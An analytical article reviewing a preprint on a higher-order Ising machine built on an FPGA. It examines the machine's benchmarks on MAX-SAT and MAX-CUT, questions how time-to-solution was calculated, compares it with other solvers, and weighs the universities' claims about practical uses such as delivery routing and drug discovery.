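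The auxiliary spins can also block useful moves. Consider a clause in which exactly two of the three variables have their listed value. The paired energy is then the same for both settings of the auxiliary spin, so it can flip back and forth freely. But its setting affects what the variables can do next:

- With the auxiliary at +1, the third variable can switch to its listed value at no cost, but switching one of the other two away from its listed value costs as much as breaking a clause.
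- With the auxiliary at −1, the costs are the other way round.

The clause stays satisfied in all these cases, and the direct version penalizes none of these moves. A variable in these problems appears in about 13 clauses. If five of them are in this state and their auxiliaries are set at random, the chance that all five allow the variable to flip is one in 32.

Part of the difference may come from how the two versions scale energy rather than from the use of pairs. In the formulas in the preprint's supplement, a failed clause raises the energy by 8 in the direct version but by only 4 in the paired version. At the same temperature, NeuroSA is therefore effectively twice as hot relative to the energy of a failed clause. Under the group's schedule, a neuron's chance of accepting a move that adds one failed clause falls to 1% after about 6 million steps in the new machine and about 13 million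 in NeuroSA. If the group's programs used the energies as printed, this could account for a factor of about two in the tenfold difference.

A shared schedule may therefore suit one machine better than the other. Ahsan and colleagues used one schedule for all problem sizes, which shows that the new machine does not need separate tuning for each size. But they do not report tuning the schedule separately for NeuroSA, so NeuroSA's best possible performance on these problems is unknown.

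An earlier study, *Efficient Optimization with Higher-Order Ising Machines*, supports the view that the pairs matter even after tuning. Bybee and colleagues simulated networks of oscillators on SATLIB problems with 20 to 250 variables, using 16 problems per size and 64 runs per problem. They searched for the parameter values that gave the best results. The higher-order version satisfied more clauses at every size. The gap was small at 20 variables and grew to about 0.75% of the clauses on the large problems, or about eight out of 1,065.

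Bybee and colleagues also tried paired versions with a larger energy difference between satisfied and failed clauses, which required up to five auxiliary spins per clause. These versions did not close the gap either. The energy scale is therefore unlikely to explain all of NeuroSA's disadvantage, although oscillators search differently from simulated annealing. *Combining Cubic Dynamical Solvers with Make/Break Heuristics to Solve SAT* (2023) similarly attributes the poor results of pairwise solvers on SAT to too many auxiliary variables and a more complex energy landscape.

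Ahsan and colleagues emphasise that the new machine reliably satisfies every clause in problems with 250 variables, which earlier second-order machines could not do. They acknowledge that Bybee and colleagues had already reported complete solutions at this size from their higher-order oscillators in 2022.

### What graph colouring adds

Ahsan and colleagues first tested colouring on G15, the MAX-CUT network with 800 nodes, by plotting the size of the cut over time for the new machine with and without colouring. Both versions climbed towards the best known cut of 3,050 links. The coloured version made larger jumps early in the run and came close to the best known cut about 500,000 time units sooner. Its lead then stayed roughly constant, so colouring did not speed up the last part of the search.

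This pattern comes from how the two versions choose their flips. Early on, when many neurons are active, the coloured version can flip dozens of spins in one step, while the arbiter version flips only one. Late in the run, almost no flip is acceptable, so parallel updates are no longer an advantage. When each neuron has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being active, the arbiter version still makes a flip in about 55% of steps, while the coloured version averages 0.11 flips per step.

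On the MAX-3SAT problems with 250 variables, the machine consistently satisfied every clause with colouring but occasionally left some unsatisfied without it. Colouring also saved time, but only about a tenth of the total time to a solution. The study included only four problems of this size, so it is hard to tell how far the gain in reliability would carry over to others.

The group did not apply colouring to NeuroSA. Auxiliary spins from different clauses never share a term, so all 1,065 of them could have the same colour and update in a single step. The original spins could keep their colours from the direct version, so the paired version would need at most one extra colour. Colouring might therefore remove much of the delay from flipping auxiliary spins one by one. Comparing NeuroSA with the new machine without colouring isolates the effect of the pairs, and the new machine does better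 in that comparison too.

### Clauses with five and seven variables

To show that the design also works at higher orders, Ahsan and colleagues tested the new machine on one MAX-5SAT problem and one MAX-7SAT problem from the 2018 SAT Competition. They ran it five times on each, for 100 million steps per run, and report that it consistently satisfied over 99% of the clauses.

The same percentage means something very different for the two problems, because a longer clause is easier to satisfy by chance. A random setting fails a five-variable clause one time in 32 and a seven-variable clause one time in 128. The table compares these baselines with the reported result and includes the largest MAX-3SAT problems for scale. The fourth column estimates the score of a program that makes 100 million random guesses and keeps the best.

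| Variables per clause | Clauses | Average random guess | Best of 100 million guesses | Most failed clauses at over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,065 | 87.5% | about 93% | 10 |
| 5 | 5,279 | 96.9% | about 98.1% | 52 |
| 7 | 10,535 | 99.2% | about 99.7% | 105 |

On MAX-5SAT, the machine satisfied over 99% of the clauses, which is clearly better than chance. It left at most 52 clauses unsatisfied, while a random guess leaves about 165 and the best of 100 million random guesses would typically leave about 98.

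For MAX-7SAT, a score of "over 99%" is not evidence that the search worked, because a random guess leaves only about 82 clauses unsatisfied and a score just above 99% would leave 105. To beat the best of 100 million guesses, the machine would have to leave fewer than about 36. The number of unsatisfied clauses would be a more useful measure than the percentage. A random problem with 120 variables and this many clauses has only about 1.7 solutions on average, so a particular problem may have none, which would make a perfect score impossible.

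Neither problem provides a comparison with a pairwise machine, which would need tens of thousands of spins for each. Bybee and colleagues also used one problem of each order and could not test their second-order oscillators on them because this required too many auxiliary variables. They split the long clauses into three-variable clauses, which also adds variables, and ran their higher-order machine on both the original and split versions. It satisfied a larger share of the clauses in the original versions. This suggests that avoiding extra variables helps at higher orders too, but the direct comparison with pairwise machines only covers clauses of up to three variables.

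## How fast is it, and how does it compare with other solvers?

On an FPGA, the machine found the best known cuts of three 800-node networks in times close to those of a 2021 Toshiba machine. On a MAX-3SAT problem with 250 variables, it typically satisfied 99% of the clauses in under a microsecond. The group reports that the FPGA was 2,500 to 3,000 times as fast as a conventional processor, but the processor ran Python, which is slow for this kind of work. The group did not time a conventional SAT solver or another higher-order machine, so its experiments cannot show whether the machine beats the best alternatives. The group's figures below come from the June 2025 preprint.

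### The FPGA design

Ahsan and colleagues used an RFSoC 4x2 board. Its main chip combines a four-core Arm processor with the configurable circuit that carries out the search. A Python program on the processor sets up the problem and generates the noise. The circuit runs at 100 MHz, so each step takes 10 nanoseconds.

The circuit stores one bit for each interaction term. At every clock tick, it does all the sums, thresholds and flips for one colour. It works out a spin's sum by adding numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, so a spin that belongs to 39 terms, about the average in the largest MAX-3SAT problems, needs six layers of adders.

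The circuit takes in one new 16-bit noise sample per tick and keeps the most recent samples in a row of registers, with one register for each spin in the largest colour group. Every sample moves along by one register at each tick. The spins in a group, which update together, therefore use different samples, but other spins reuse each sample over the following ticks.

This requires far fewer random numbers. It also means that one unusually large sample gives a series of spins, one after another, a chance to make an uphill move. The preprint does not report testing whether this affects the search.

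### Two definitions of time-to-solution

A randomised solver may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so the length of one run is a poor guide to how long a user would have to wait. Mohseni and colleagues list time-to-solution as a standard measure for Ising machines. Like Toshiba, Ahsan and colleagues define it for MAX-CUT as the computing time needed to find the best known solution with 99% probability.

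If each run succeeds with probability P, the probability that r runs all fail is (1 − P)ʳ. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives the number of runs needed. With T for the time per run, the time-to-solution is

T × log(0.01) / log(1 − P).

For example, if a run takes 1 millisecond and succeeds one time in ten, the time-to-solution is about 44 milliseconds. If P is above 99%, one run is enough, so the time-to-solution is T.

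For MAX-SAT, the group instead takes the median time to reach a target, such as 99% of the clauses, and gives failed runs a large value. This median can be low even if many runs fail. A median of 1 microsecond means only that half of the runs reached the target within 1 microsecond. A user would need about 6.6 runs of that length to be 99% sure of reaching the target, according to the formula above.

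The group changed definitions because longer runs on G15 did not raise the success rate, so the formula gave longer times. That result is correct, because a longer run that is no more likely to succeed wastes time, but the group sees it as a flaw in the formula.

### MAX-CUT against NeuroSA and Toshiba's machine

Toshiba's method, simulated bifurcation, is a classical algorithm that represents each spin by a particle moving along a line. Each particle starts with a single resting point, which splits during the run into two, one on either side of zero. The side where the particle ends up gives the spin's value. All the particles move at once, so the method suits parallel hardware. The preprint calls Toshiba's machine the state of the art and takes the machine's figures from a 2021 paper.

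The table gives the results in the preprint's supplement for three networks from the Gset collection. The cuts in brackets are the best known.

| Network | NeuroSA | Toshiba | New machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| G4 (11,646) | 11,641 in 540 s | 11,646 in 0.059 s | 11,646 in 0.03 s |
| G11 (564) | 564 in 525 s | 564 in 0.020 s | 564 in 0.10 s |
| G15 (3,050) | 3,049 in 480 s | 3,050 in 1.2 s | 3,050 in 0.17 s |

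By these figures, the new machine is between 2,800 and 18,000 times as fast as NeuroSA, and it finds slightly better cuts on two of the networks. Most of the speed difference probably comes from the hardware, since NeuroSA ran on a conventional processor and the SpiNNaker2 chip rather than an FPGA. The new machine also uses graph colouring to update many spins at once. Its main advantage does not apply here, because MAX-CUT has only pairwise terms. NeuroSA's times are for reaching its own best cut, which is an easier target on G4 and G15.

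The comparison with Toshiba is closer, since both machines reach the best known cut on all three networks. The new machine is twice as fast on G4 and seven times as fast on G15, but takes five times as long on G11. Both groups chose the best of several settings for each network, from three cooling speeds for Ahsan and colleagues and five time steps for Toshiba. Neither machine's time-to-solution includes the time spent on the other settings.

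### A problem with the time per run

The published times for the new machine seem to be based on runs that are too short. At the cooling speed used for these results, a run lasts up to 1 million steps, or 10 milliseconds, and stops early only if it reaches the best known cut. The supplement gives the success rates, so readers can work out the time per run that the group used in the formula.

| Network | Success rate | Time per run implied | Published time-to-solution | Time-to-solution with 10 ms runs | Toshiba |
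|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | 11.3% | 0.8 ms | 0.03 s | 0.38 s | 0.059 s |
| G11 | 7.5% | 1.7 ms | 0.10 s | 0.59 s | 0.020 s |
| G15 | 5.3% | 2.0 ms | 0.17 s | 0.85 s | 1.2 s |

The most likely explanation is that the group used the typical length of a successful run. But around nine in ten runs fail, and each failed run takes the full 10 milliseconds. Counting failed runs at 10 milliseconds each gives the times in the fifth column, which are 5 to 13 times as long as the published ones.

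A user could avoid some of this waste by stopping every run early. If the implied times are the medians for successful runs, stopping all runs at those times would lose half the successes, and the time-to-solution would be about 0.06 seconds on G4, 0.20 on G11 and 0.34 on G15.

By all three of these calculations, the new machine is faster than Toshiba's on G15 and slower on G11. On G4, it could be twice as fast, equally fast or more than six times slower, depending on the calculation. These results support the preprint's description of the two machines as comparable, but three networks are too few to show that either is faster in general.

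### MAX-3SAT in under a microsecond

Ahsan and colleagues ran the FPGA on four satisfiable MAX-3SAT problems from the SATLIB library, one at each of four sizes from 50 to 250 variables. In the 320-microsecond runs at eight cooling speeds, slower cooling brought the median share of satisfied clauses closer to 100% at every size and made the results more consistent.

They then measured how long the machine took to reach a fixed target. Fast cooling did best on this measure, although slow cooling gave the best solutions. Cooling ten times more slowly made the median time nearly ten times as long. With the fastest schedule for each target, the median time at 250 variables was 0.34 microseconds to satisfy 97% of the clauses and 0.89 microseconds to satisfy 99%.

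These times correspond to 34 and 89 clock ticks. A random network as dense as this problem needs roughly ten colours, so a full pass through the variables should take about ten ticks. The machine therefore reached 97% after three or four passes and 99% after about nine. The 97% target allows 31 unsatisfied clauses and the 99% target allows 10, compared with about 133 at a random starting point.

The machine reaches 97% mostly by making moves that reduce the number of broken clauses. In the fastest schedule, the temperature falls below 1 after ten ticks. On the energy scale in the supplement, the machine then accepts less than 2% of moves that would break one more clause. The result shows how quickly the circuit can make easy improvements, but it is a much weaker test of whether the machine can escape local minima, which is the annealer's purpose.

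The phrase "fast discovery of near-optimal solutions" in IISc's announcement describes these results fairly. But a user with a satisfiable problem usually wants every clause satisfied, and the preprint gives no FPGA time for that. The tests on a conventional processor allow a rough estimate. NeuroSA's successful runs took at most 100 million steps, and the new machine needed about a tenth as many. If that means about 10 million steps, the FPGA would take around 0.1 seconds with the same schedule, about 100,000 times as long as it took to reach 99%. A faster schedule might shorten this.

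### Problems that no setting can satisfy

The group also ran the FPGA on 28 SATLIB problems that have no complete solution, four at each of seven sizes from 100 to 250 variables. It ran each problem ten times with slow cooling and recorded the best result. At least one clause must fail in any such problem, so a result with exactly one failed clause is optimal.

| Variables | Clauses | Problems with one failed clause | Problems with two failed clauses |
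|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 430 | 3 | 1 |
| 125 | 538 | 4 | 0 |
| 150 | 645 | 3 | 1 |
| 175 | 753 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 | 860 | 2 | 2 |
| 225 | 960 | 2 | 2 |
| 250 | 1,065 | 2 | 2 |

The machine therefore found a provably optimal answer to 20 of the 28 problems, including two of the largest. This is better evidence of a thorough search than the times to 97% and 99%. The other eight results may also be optimal, since some of these problems might require two failed clauses, but the preprint does not include this information. An exact MAX-SAT solver, which proves that no better answer exists, could determine whether they are.

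The preprint says the machine found these answers "in a short time", but does not give the time. It also points out that many local search programs do worse on unsatisfiable problems than on satisfiable ones. It does not run any of these programs on the 28 problems, so the results do not show whether the machine has less of this weakness than they do.

### How much of the speedup comes from the baseline?

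To measure the benefit of the FPGA, Ahsan and colleagues wrote the same algorithm in Python, with the same 16-bit noise, and ran it on an Intel Ultra 9 185H, a laptop processor. The FPGA reached the 97% and 99% targets 2,500 to 3,000 times as fast.

At that ratio, each step that took 10 nanoseconds on the FPGA took 25 to 30 microseconds in Python, or more than 100,000 clock cycles at the processor's top speed of 5.1 GHz. The step itself requires far less work, since updating one colour in the largest problem takes about 1,000 additions if the program skips the zeros in the table of spins and terms.

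A program compiled from a language such as C might therefore need about 1 microsecond per step, even at several clock cycles per addition. By this rough estimate, the speedup would fall to about 100. The laptop could also do several runs at once on its cores. An FPGA 100 times as fast as a single processor core would still be useful, but the published ratio mostly reflects the choice of programming language.

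The FPGA times also leave out the time spent generating noise and starting the data transfers. The group calculates them by counting clock ticks and multiplying by 10 nanoseconds, and reports that the result almost matches the measured time of the search itself. The count is therefore a good measure of the solver circuit's speed, but a user waits longer, because generating even 34 random numbers in Python takes more than 0.34 microseconds.

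Generating noise probably slows long runs too. To keep up with the circuit, the board's processor would have to produce a noise sample every 10 nanoseconds, and each sample requires a random number and a logarithm. Python on a small embedded processor would probably take several times as long. This delay is a limit of the prototype rather than the design, because a noise generator built into the circuit could remove it.

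The published times also exclude the time spent preparing each problem, which includes multiplying out the clauses, colouring the spins and configuring the chip. When a search lasts less than a microsecond, this preparation probably takes up nearly all of the total time. It would matter less for a problem that needs many long runs.

### Conventional SAT solvers

The preprint contains no timings for conventional SAT or MAX-SAT solvers, the programs a user would otherwise choose. Of the two main kinds, complete solvers search systematically and can prove that a problem has no solution. Local search solvers start from a random setting and change one variable at a time, usually one in an unsatisfied clause. Local search is the closer comparison because the new machine works in a similar way and also cannot prove that a problem has no solution.

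The SATLIB problems are not a demanding test for such programs. The library dates from around 2000 and labels each of these random problems as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Showing that a problem is unsatisfiable requires a proof, so complete solvers must already have settled the unsatisfiable 250-variable problems by the time these were added to the library. Solvers and processors have improved greatly since then, and specialists generally regard random problems of this size as small.

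Improvements in conventional solvers have made it harder for Ising machines in general to compete. The 2023 study *Augmented Electronic Ising Machine as an Effective SAT Solver* found that, largely for this reason, a basic Ising machine gave no meaningful speedup on SAT problems with three variables per clause. An extended design, with third-order terms and a search method tailored to SAT, did much better in simulations. Third-order terms may therefore be necessary for a competitive machine, but the extended design also needed a better way of choosing which variables to flip.

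A fair comparison would give both solvers the same problems and the same target, preferably all clauses satisfied, and would include preparation time. The new machine has the advantage of testing many variables every 10 nanoseconds. A good local search program makes fewer flips per second but selects them more carefully, so it may need far fewer in total. Only a direct test would show which effect is larger.

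Mohseni and colleagues name several algorithms known to improve substantially on simulated annealing. One is parallel tempering, which runs copies of the search at different temperatures and adjusts each copy's temperature according to how well that copy is doing. The Washington University group did not compare its machine with any of these algorithms.

### Other higher-order machines

Ahsan and colleagues do not compare their machine's speed with that of earlier solvers for higher-order terms. *Efficient Optimization with Higher-Order Ising Machines* reports simulations of oscillators on ordinary computers, so its results concern the quality of solutions and the number of components, not the speed of real hardware. In 2024, Hizzani and colleagues described a design that uses memristors. Ahsan and colleagues say that such hardware uses the natural randomness of its devices to save time and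 energy, but that limited precision and differences between components make analogue machines hard to scale up.

The closest comparison would be with the 2024 FPGA machine of Nikhar and colleagues, who benchmarked it on the same kind of parity problem that Ahsan and colleagues used in their first test. But Ahsan and colleagues did not time that test, which had only ten variables. Running both machines on larger parity problems would be a simple way to compare them.

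Prova and colleagues reported that avoiding extra variables made one type of machine up to four times faster. This speedup is relative to the same type of machine, so it cannot be compared with a speedup over Python.

### The Ising machines of 2025 and 2026

The new machine is much smaller than the largest digital Ising machines. The biggest problems in the preprint's FPGA tests have 800 spins. Zhang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Scale Ising Machines with Cluster Mean-Field Theory*, ran a network of about 4 million spins on four graphics processors. They divided the network into four clusters, and each processor updated its own cluster for many steps, using averages in place of the current values of spins in the other clusters. The processors occasionally exchanged new averages.

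Splitting the network across four graphics processors reached a similar energy up to 15 times as fast as using a single processor for the whole network. The speedup could exceed fourfold because a single processor slows down sharply when a network outgrows its fast on-chip memory.

Using averages makes the energy fall more slowly, as Zhang and colleagues found on a smaller network of 512 spins. When they kept the network whole, ten times as many updates reduced the remaining excess energy by a factor of about 2.3. When they split it into four clusters, the factor was about 1.6, even though they kept changing the boundaries between clusters. These networks contain only pairwise terms, so the results show how large such machines can grow, but not how well they would handle SAT problems.

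Machines built from new kinds of devices are still much smaller. The prototype in *Intrinsic annealing in a hybrid memristor-magnetic tunnel junction Ising machine* found the optimal cut of a 24-node network after about 7,000 single-spin updates. It also coloured a ten-node network correctly with three colours, using 30 spins. A laptop could check every possible cut of the 24-node network in well under a minute, so the prototype tests the devices rather than their speed on hard problems.

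On G15, the new machine tests about 114 spins per tick, or 11 billion per second. Camsari's million-spin network of FPGAs makes roughly 90 times as many updates per second, but it uses several chips instead of one, and a higher update rate helps only if the updates lead to a solution.

Ahsan and colleagues report no energy measurements for their FPGA, so its energy efficiency is unknown. Other groups do report energy, but usually relative to a machine they chose themselves. *A detailed algorithmic study on a reuse-aware, near memory, all-digital Ising machine* describes SACHI, a design that turns part of a processor's existing cache memory into an Ising machine. Compared with BRIM, an oscillator machine, SACHI was 36 to 300 times as fast on four types of problem and used 72 to 80 times less energy. SACHI's designers chose BRIM as the main comparison because, according to the paper, it was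 the only earlier work in the field familiar to computer architects.

These ratios cannot be combined into a ranking because they use different baselines: Python, a single graphics processor and BRIM. In their 2022 review, Mohseni and colleagues concluded that digital hardware performed best on common benchmarks, but that the result depended on the problem. The new machine's results fit that conclusion, since it is slower than Toshiba's on one of the networks G11 and G15 and faster on the other, though both have 800 nodes.

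### What others need to check the results

The test problems are public, and the preprint identifies most of them precisely. It also gives pseudocode, the cooling schedules and the number of runs. A programmer could use these to write a software version and check the success rates, but would first have to correct the sign error in the pseudocode and choose values for the noise constants that the preprint leaves out.

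The FPGA results are harder to reproduce because they depend on the circuit's design files. According to the preprint, these files, the rest of the code and the data behind the figures are available only on reasonable request. Data on individual runs would be especially useful for MAX-CUT, because they would show how long the failed runs took and so settle the question about the time per run. *Nature Communications* normally publishes referees' reports with its papers, and these could show whether the referees asked about the Python baseline or conventional solvers.

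Anyone who wants to build on the work commercially may have to consider patents. The preprint lists Chakrabartty as an inventor on US and international patents associated with Fowler-Nordheim dynamical systems. Washington University manages the rights. The other ten authors declare no competing interests. The preprint does not give the patent numbers or specify whether the patents cover the digital emulation used in its experiments as well as the physical devices.

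## How far is this from supply chains, traffic and new compounds?

The practical uses the two universities name are well beyond anything the group has tested. The group's figures below come from its June 2025 preprint, in which Ahsan and colleagues test the machine only on MAX-CUT, MAX-SAT and parity problems with at most 800 spins. A delivery route through 50 stops takes 2,500 spins in the standard encoding. That encoding has no terms above second order, so the machine's main advantage would not help.

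### The uses that the universities name

The preprint tests none of the applications that WashU and IISc mention. WashU lists supply chain routes, city traffic systems and optimised chemical compounds, and IISc adds logistics networks, microchip routing, cryptographic locks and protein folding.

WashU also says a discovery machine can find the best solution "even with trillions of factors". If "factors" means combinations, the group's test problems already have far more than that, since 41 yes/no choices are enough to give more than two trillion. If it means variables, a trillion is more than a billion times as many as the machine has handled.

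Chakrabartty says in the announcement that the approach is "general enough you can apply it to any complex problem". Every problem in NP has an Ising version, but someone first has to write a formula that scores every possible answer. This is often feasible for supply chains and traffic, because planners know many of the distances and costs. A near-optimal plan still saves money, so a machine that finds good solutions quickly could be useful.

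Approximate solutions are much less useful in cryptography, because a key that meets 99% of the conditions doesn't work. The FPGA's fast times to satisfy 99% of clauses are therefore little evidence of how it would perform there. Problem size is also an obstacle. The Ising machine built by Aadit and colleagues factored a 32-bit number, while the numbers that protect RSA encryption typically have at least 2,048 bits.

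For new compounds, the formula is the hard part. A machine can find the molecule with the best predicted properties, but the molecule will be poor if the predictions are. Protein folding has the same difficulty. The neural network AlphaFold largely avoids the search by learning from known structures, though it predicts the folded shape, not the path the chain takes to reach it.

The parity problem is closest to practical use. In 2024 three of the eleven authors, Nandi, Thakur and Chakrabartty, published a parity solver for decoding LDPC codes, a kind of error-correcting code that Wi-Fi and 5G use. The sparse parity equations in these codes suit the new design well, but the preprint's own parity test has only ten equations.

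### A delivery route written as spins

*Ising formulations of many NP problems* (Lucas, 2013) gives the standard encoding for the travelling salesman problem. Each spin represents one stop at one position in the route, and is +1 if the van visits that stop at that position. With 50 stops, fixing the first one reduces the number of spins from 2,500 to 2,401 (49²).

The energy has two parts:

E = A × (penalty for broken rules) + B × (length of the route).

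Each stop must have exactly one position, and each position must have exactly one stop. A stop that appears n times adds (1 − n)² to the penalty, so missing a stop adds as much as visiting it twice. A position with n stops adds the same penalty. To account for the route's length, the energy also includes the distance between each pair of stops in consecutive positions.

If the van can drive between any two stops and returns to the start, the full version has the following pairwise terms.

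| Spins that interact | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same stop, different positions | 61,250 |
| Same position, different stops | 61,250 |
| Different stops, consecutive positions | 122,500 |
| Total | 245,000 |

Each spin interacts with 196 others, compared with about 12 in the MAX-CUT network G15. The encoding also allows settings that are not routes. The 2,500 spins have about 4 × 10⁷⁵² possible settings, but there are only 3 × 10⁶² different round trips.

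Conventional programs avoid this problem by storing the route as an ordered list. One common move reverses a section of the list, which always produces another valid route. If distances are the same in both directions, the program has to recalculate only two legs. In the spin version, reversing a section of ten stops means flipping 20 spins.

Fifty stops is also a small problem by conventional standards. In 1954, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found a tour of 49 American cities and proved it was the shortest. By 2006, a conventional program had solved a problem with 85,900 points. Hardware demonstrations of the spin encoding have been much smaller. *Energy-efficient superparamagnetic Ising machine and its application to traveling salesman problems* (2023) describes using 81 spins for a nine-city problem with only 20,160 possible round trips.

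Real deliveries have more rules, such as time windows and limits on what each van can carry. The nine-city study shows how to add one such rule, a required order for some of the cities, by giving the required sequence a negative "distance". Other rules may need extra spins as well as extra penalties.

### Choosing the penalties

If the penalty is too low, the best setting of the spins may not be a valid route. Suppose B is 1 per kilometre and one customer is 40 km from both neighbouring stops. Leaving out this customer removes 80 km from the route but breaks two rules, because the customer is not assigned a position and one position is left empty. If A is 30, the penalty is only 60, so the lowest-energy plan skips the customer.

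Lucas avoids this by requiring A to be greater than B times the longest distance. If B is 1 and that distance is 40 km, A could be 41. But a high penalty makes the search harder. Starting from a valid route, any single flip breaks two rules and adds 82 in penalties. Removing a stop that is 5 km from each neighbour saves 10, so the energy rises by 72.

Swapping two stops takes four flips, so the search has to make a climb like this even if the new route is only 1 km shorter. At a temperature of 1, where a 1 km difference matters, simulated annealing accepts a rise of 72 about five times in 10³² attempts. At a temperature of 10, it accepts about one in 1,300, but a route that is 1 km longer is then only about 10% less likely than the shorter one. A temperature high enough to let the search move between routes is therefore too high for it to distinguish well between them.

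*Quantum Computing, Ising Formulation, and the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) discusses a version of the problem in which some roads do not exist, and suggests much higher penalties for using a missing road or being in two places at once. These penalties would discourage impossible routes, but they would also raise the energy barriers between valid ones.

High penalties also require more precise weights. To represent distances to the nearest 100 metres alongside a penalty of 82, the hardware needs about 820 levels, or ten bits. Some very large machines have far less precision. *Effectiveness of Hybrid Optimization Method for Quantum Annealing Machines* (2025) lists an optical machine with 100,000 spins but only two-bit weights, and a chip with 61,952 spins, three-bit weights and connections only between immediate neighbours on a grid. A machine with enough spins for a route may therefore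 still be unable to fit it.

### Memory and parallel updates

At one bit per interaction term, the group's FPGA design would store 247,500 bits for the 50-stop route, including the first-order terms, compared with 4,661 for G15. The full table of spins and terms would have about 619 million entries, 99 times as many as the table of spin pairs in a second-order machine. Without the zeros, each machine would store about half a million entries.

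The weights would take up about 0.3 megabytes at ten bits each, which is manageable. A design built specifically for routes could store much less, since the 122,500 distance terms use only 1,225 different distances. But the number of pairwise terms grows with the cube of the number of stops. A route with 1,000 stops needs a million spins and about two billion pairwise terms, which would take up 2.5 gigabytes if the machine stores each one separately. *A detailed algorithmic study on a reuse-aware, near memory, all-digital Ising machine* lists heavy data movement among the weaknesses of machines that update spins step by step, and a table this large would add to that movement.

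Graph colouring would help less than it does on G15. The distances raise the minimum number of colours from 50 to 100, because all 100 spins for any two consecutive positions interact with one another. With 100 colours, the machine could update 25 spins at a time, or 1% of the total, compared with 14% on G15. It also could not make the four flips in a swap in one step, because spins for the same stop always have different colours.

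A different encoding could use higher-order terms. Each position could store its stop's number in binary, as Glos, Krawiec and Zimborás proposed for quantum computers in *Space-efficient binary optimization for variational quantum computing* (2022). Six bits are enough for 50 stops, so the route would take 300 spins instead of 2,500. The Washington University machine could run this version directly, while a pairwise machine would need auxiliary spins.

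Although this encoding uses fewer spins, it could have slightly more terms than the standard one. Comparing the numbers at two positions involves up to 12 spins at once, and multiplying everything out gives up to about 276,000 terms. Every spin would share a term with every other, so colouring would allow no parallel updates. Changing one bit of a valid route would still break a rule. The group has not tested an encoding of this kind, so it is unclear whether having fewer spins would make up for these drawbacks.

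### Evidence from practical problems

Researchers have applied other Ising machines to many practical problems. *Effectiveness of Hybrid Optimization Method for Quantum Annealing Machines* cites 28 such studies, including eight on traffic, eight on simulating materials, three on investment portfolios and two on biology. These studies show that people can translate a wide range of problems into spins. To show that the machines are useful, researchers also have to compare them with the software a company or laboratory would otherwise use.

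In industry, that software is often a commercial program such as Gurobi or CPLEX. These programs use branch-and-bound, which divides the possible solutions into groups and discards any group that cannot contain a better solution than the best found so far. They can also calculate a limit on how far their current answer is from the optimum, which an Ising machine normally cannot do.

*Parallelizable Search-Space Decomposition for Large-Scale Combinatorial Optimization Problems Using Ising Machines* (2026) combines an Ising machine with a conventional solver. Conventional programs usually treat a problem as a single task, which makes very large problems hard to divide among processors. In the study, the Ising machine does fast preprocessing to help break up the search, and the conventional solver then works on the parts in parallel. An Ising machine could therefore be useful in industry even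 if it doesn't outperform conventional software on its own.

In 2025, D-Wave reported that its hybrid service, which divides work between a quantum annealer and conventional processors, had cut the time the carmaker Ford Otosan needed to schedule production of 1,000 vehicles from 30 minutes to less than five. This is a real industrial use, but the comparison is with Ford Otosan's earlier process, so it does not show how much the quantum annealer contributed or whether better conventional software would have done as well.

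In their 2022 review, Mohseni and colleagues wrote that a scalable Ising machine that outperformed standard computers "could have a huge impact". The examples from 2025 and 2026 support a more modest role for Ising machines, as one part of a larger system. These examples come from other machines, so they are only indirect evidence about the Washington University design.

Circuit problems would be a good test of that design, because engineers already use SAT solvers to generate tests for chips and to check that two circuits do the same thing. *On the Limits of Ising Machines for Circuit-Derived SAT* (2025) cites a public collection of problems from both tasks. Industrial SAT problems often contain clusters of closely connected variables, which conventional solvers can exploit. Ahsan and colleagues used random SAT problems, which lack this structure, so performance on industrial problems could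 be better or worse than their results suggest.

### Two meanings of "discovery"

WashU uses "discovery" to mean finding the best option in a specified problem. The usual scientific meaning is broader and includes new hypotheses, mechanisms and proofs, which an Ising machine cannot produce by itself. It needs a list of variables and a formula for the energy before it can start, and it cannot identify anything missing from that formula.

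Robin, a system from the research non-profit FutureHouse, is designed for discovery in this broader sense. *Nature* published a paper on it in May 2026, the same month as one on Google's Co-Scientist, which also generates and ranks research hypotheses. In Robin, several AI agents based on language models search the scientific literature, propose experiments and analyse the results. Human researchers do the laboratory work.

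FutureHouse used Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The system proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this. After analysing a first round of experiments, it proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which increased this activity in cells in the laboratory. This result supports the hypothesis but does not yet show that the drug treats the disease in patients.

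A solver could do part of the work inside such a system. Suppose a laboratory can test only ten of 200 candidate drugs, which gives about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ possible batches. An energy function could reward promising drugs and penalise pairs so similar that testing both would add little. An Ising machine could then search for the best batch using 200 spins, but the limit of ten would link every pair of spins, so the machine could not update them in parallel. The AI system or the researchers would still have to supply the candidates and their scores.

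Kitai and colleagues built a loop of this kind in *Designing metamaterials with quantum annealing and factorization machines* (2020). They wanted a layered material that radiates heat at particular wavelengths. A simple machine-learning model predicted how well each design would work, and a D-Wave annealer searched for the design with the best prediction. The researchers then simulated that design and used the result to improve the model before the next round. An Ising machine is more likely to help find new compounds through repeated rounds like these than through a single search.

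### Do AI models "stall" on these problems?

IISc writes that AI models can write novels but "stall" when given a logistics network, a microchip to route or a cryptographic lock. Early tests of language models partly support this. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang et al., 2023) tested models by giving them earlier routes with their lengths and asking for shorter ones. The models found the shortest route in every ten-city test, but on larger problems a simple rule for inserting cities one by one produced better routes.

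Those models had to write out the routes themselves. A model that can run code can instead write a search program or pass the problem to an existing solver, and conventional solvers handle 50 stops easily. The user still gets the route, so the practical question is whether the new machine is a better solver for the AI model to use.

Language models can also improve the search methods. In FunSearch, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, a language model repeatedly rewrites a short program, and an automatic test scores each version. One of its targets was bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. The resulting programs used fewer containers than two standard rules did.

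Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applied the same idea to larger programs in 2025. It produced a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which is a kind of logistics problem. Google DeepMind reported that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. So IISc's statement was already wrong as a general claim when it appeared in 2026.

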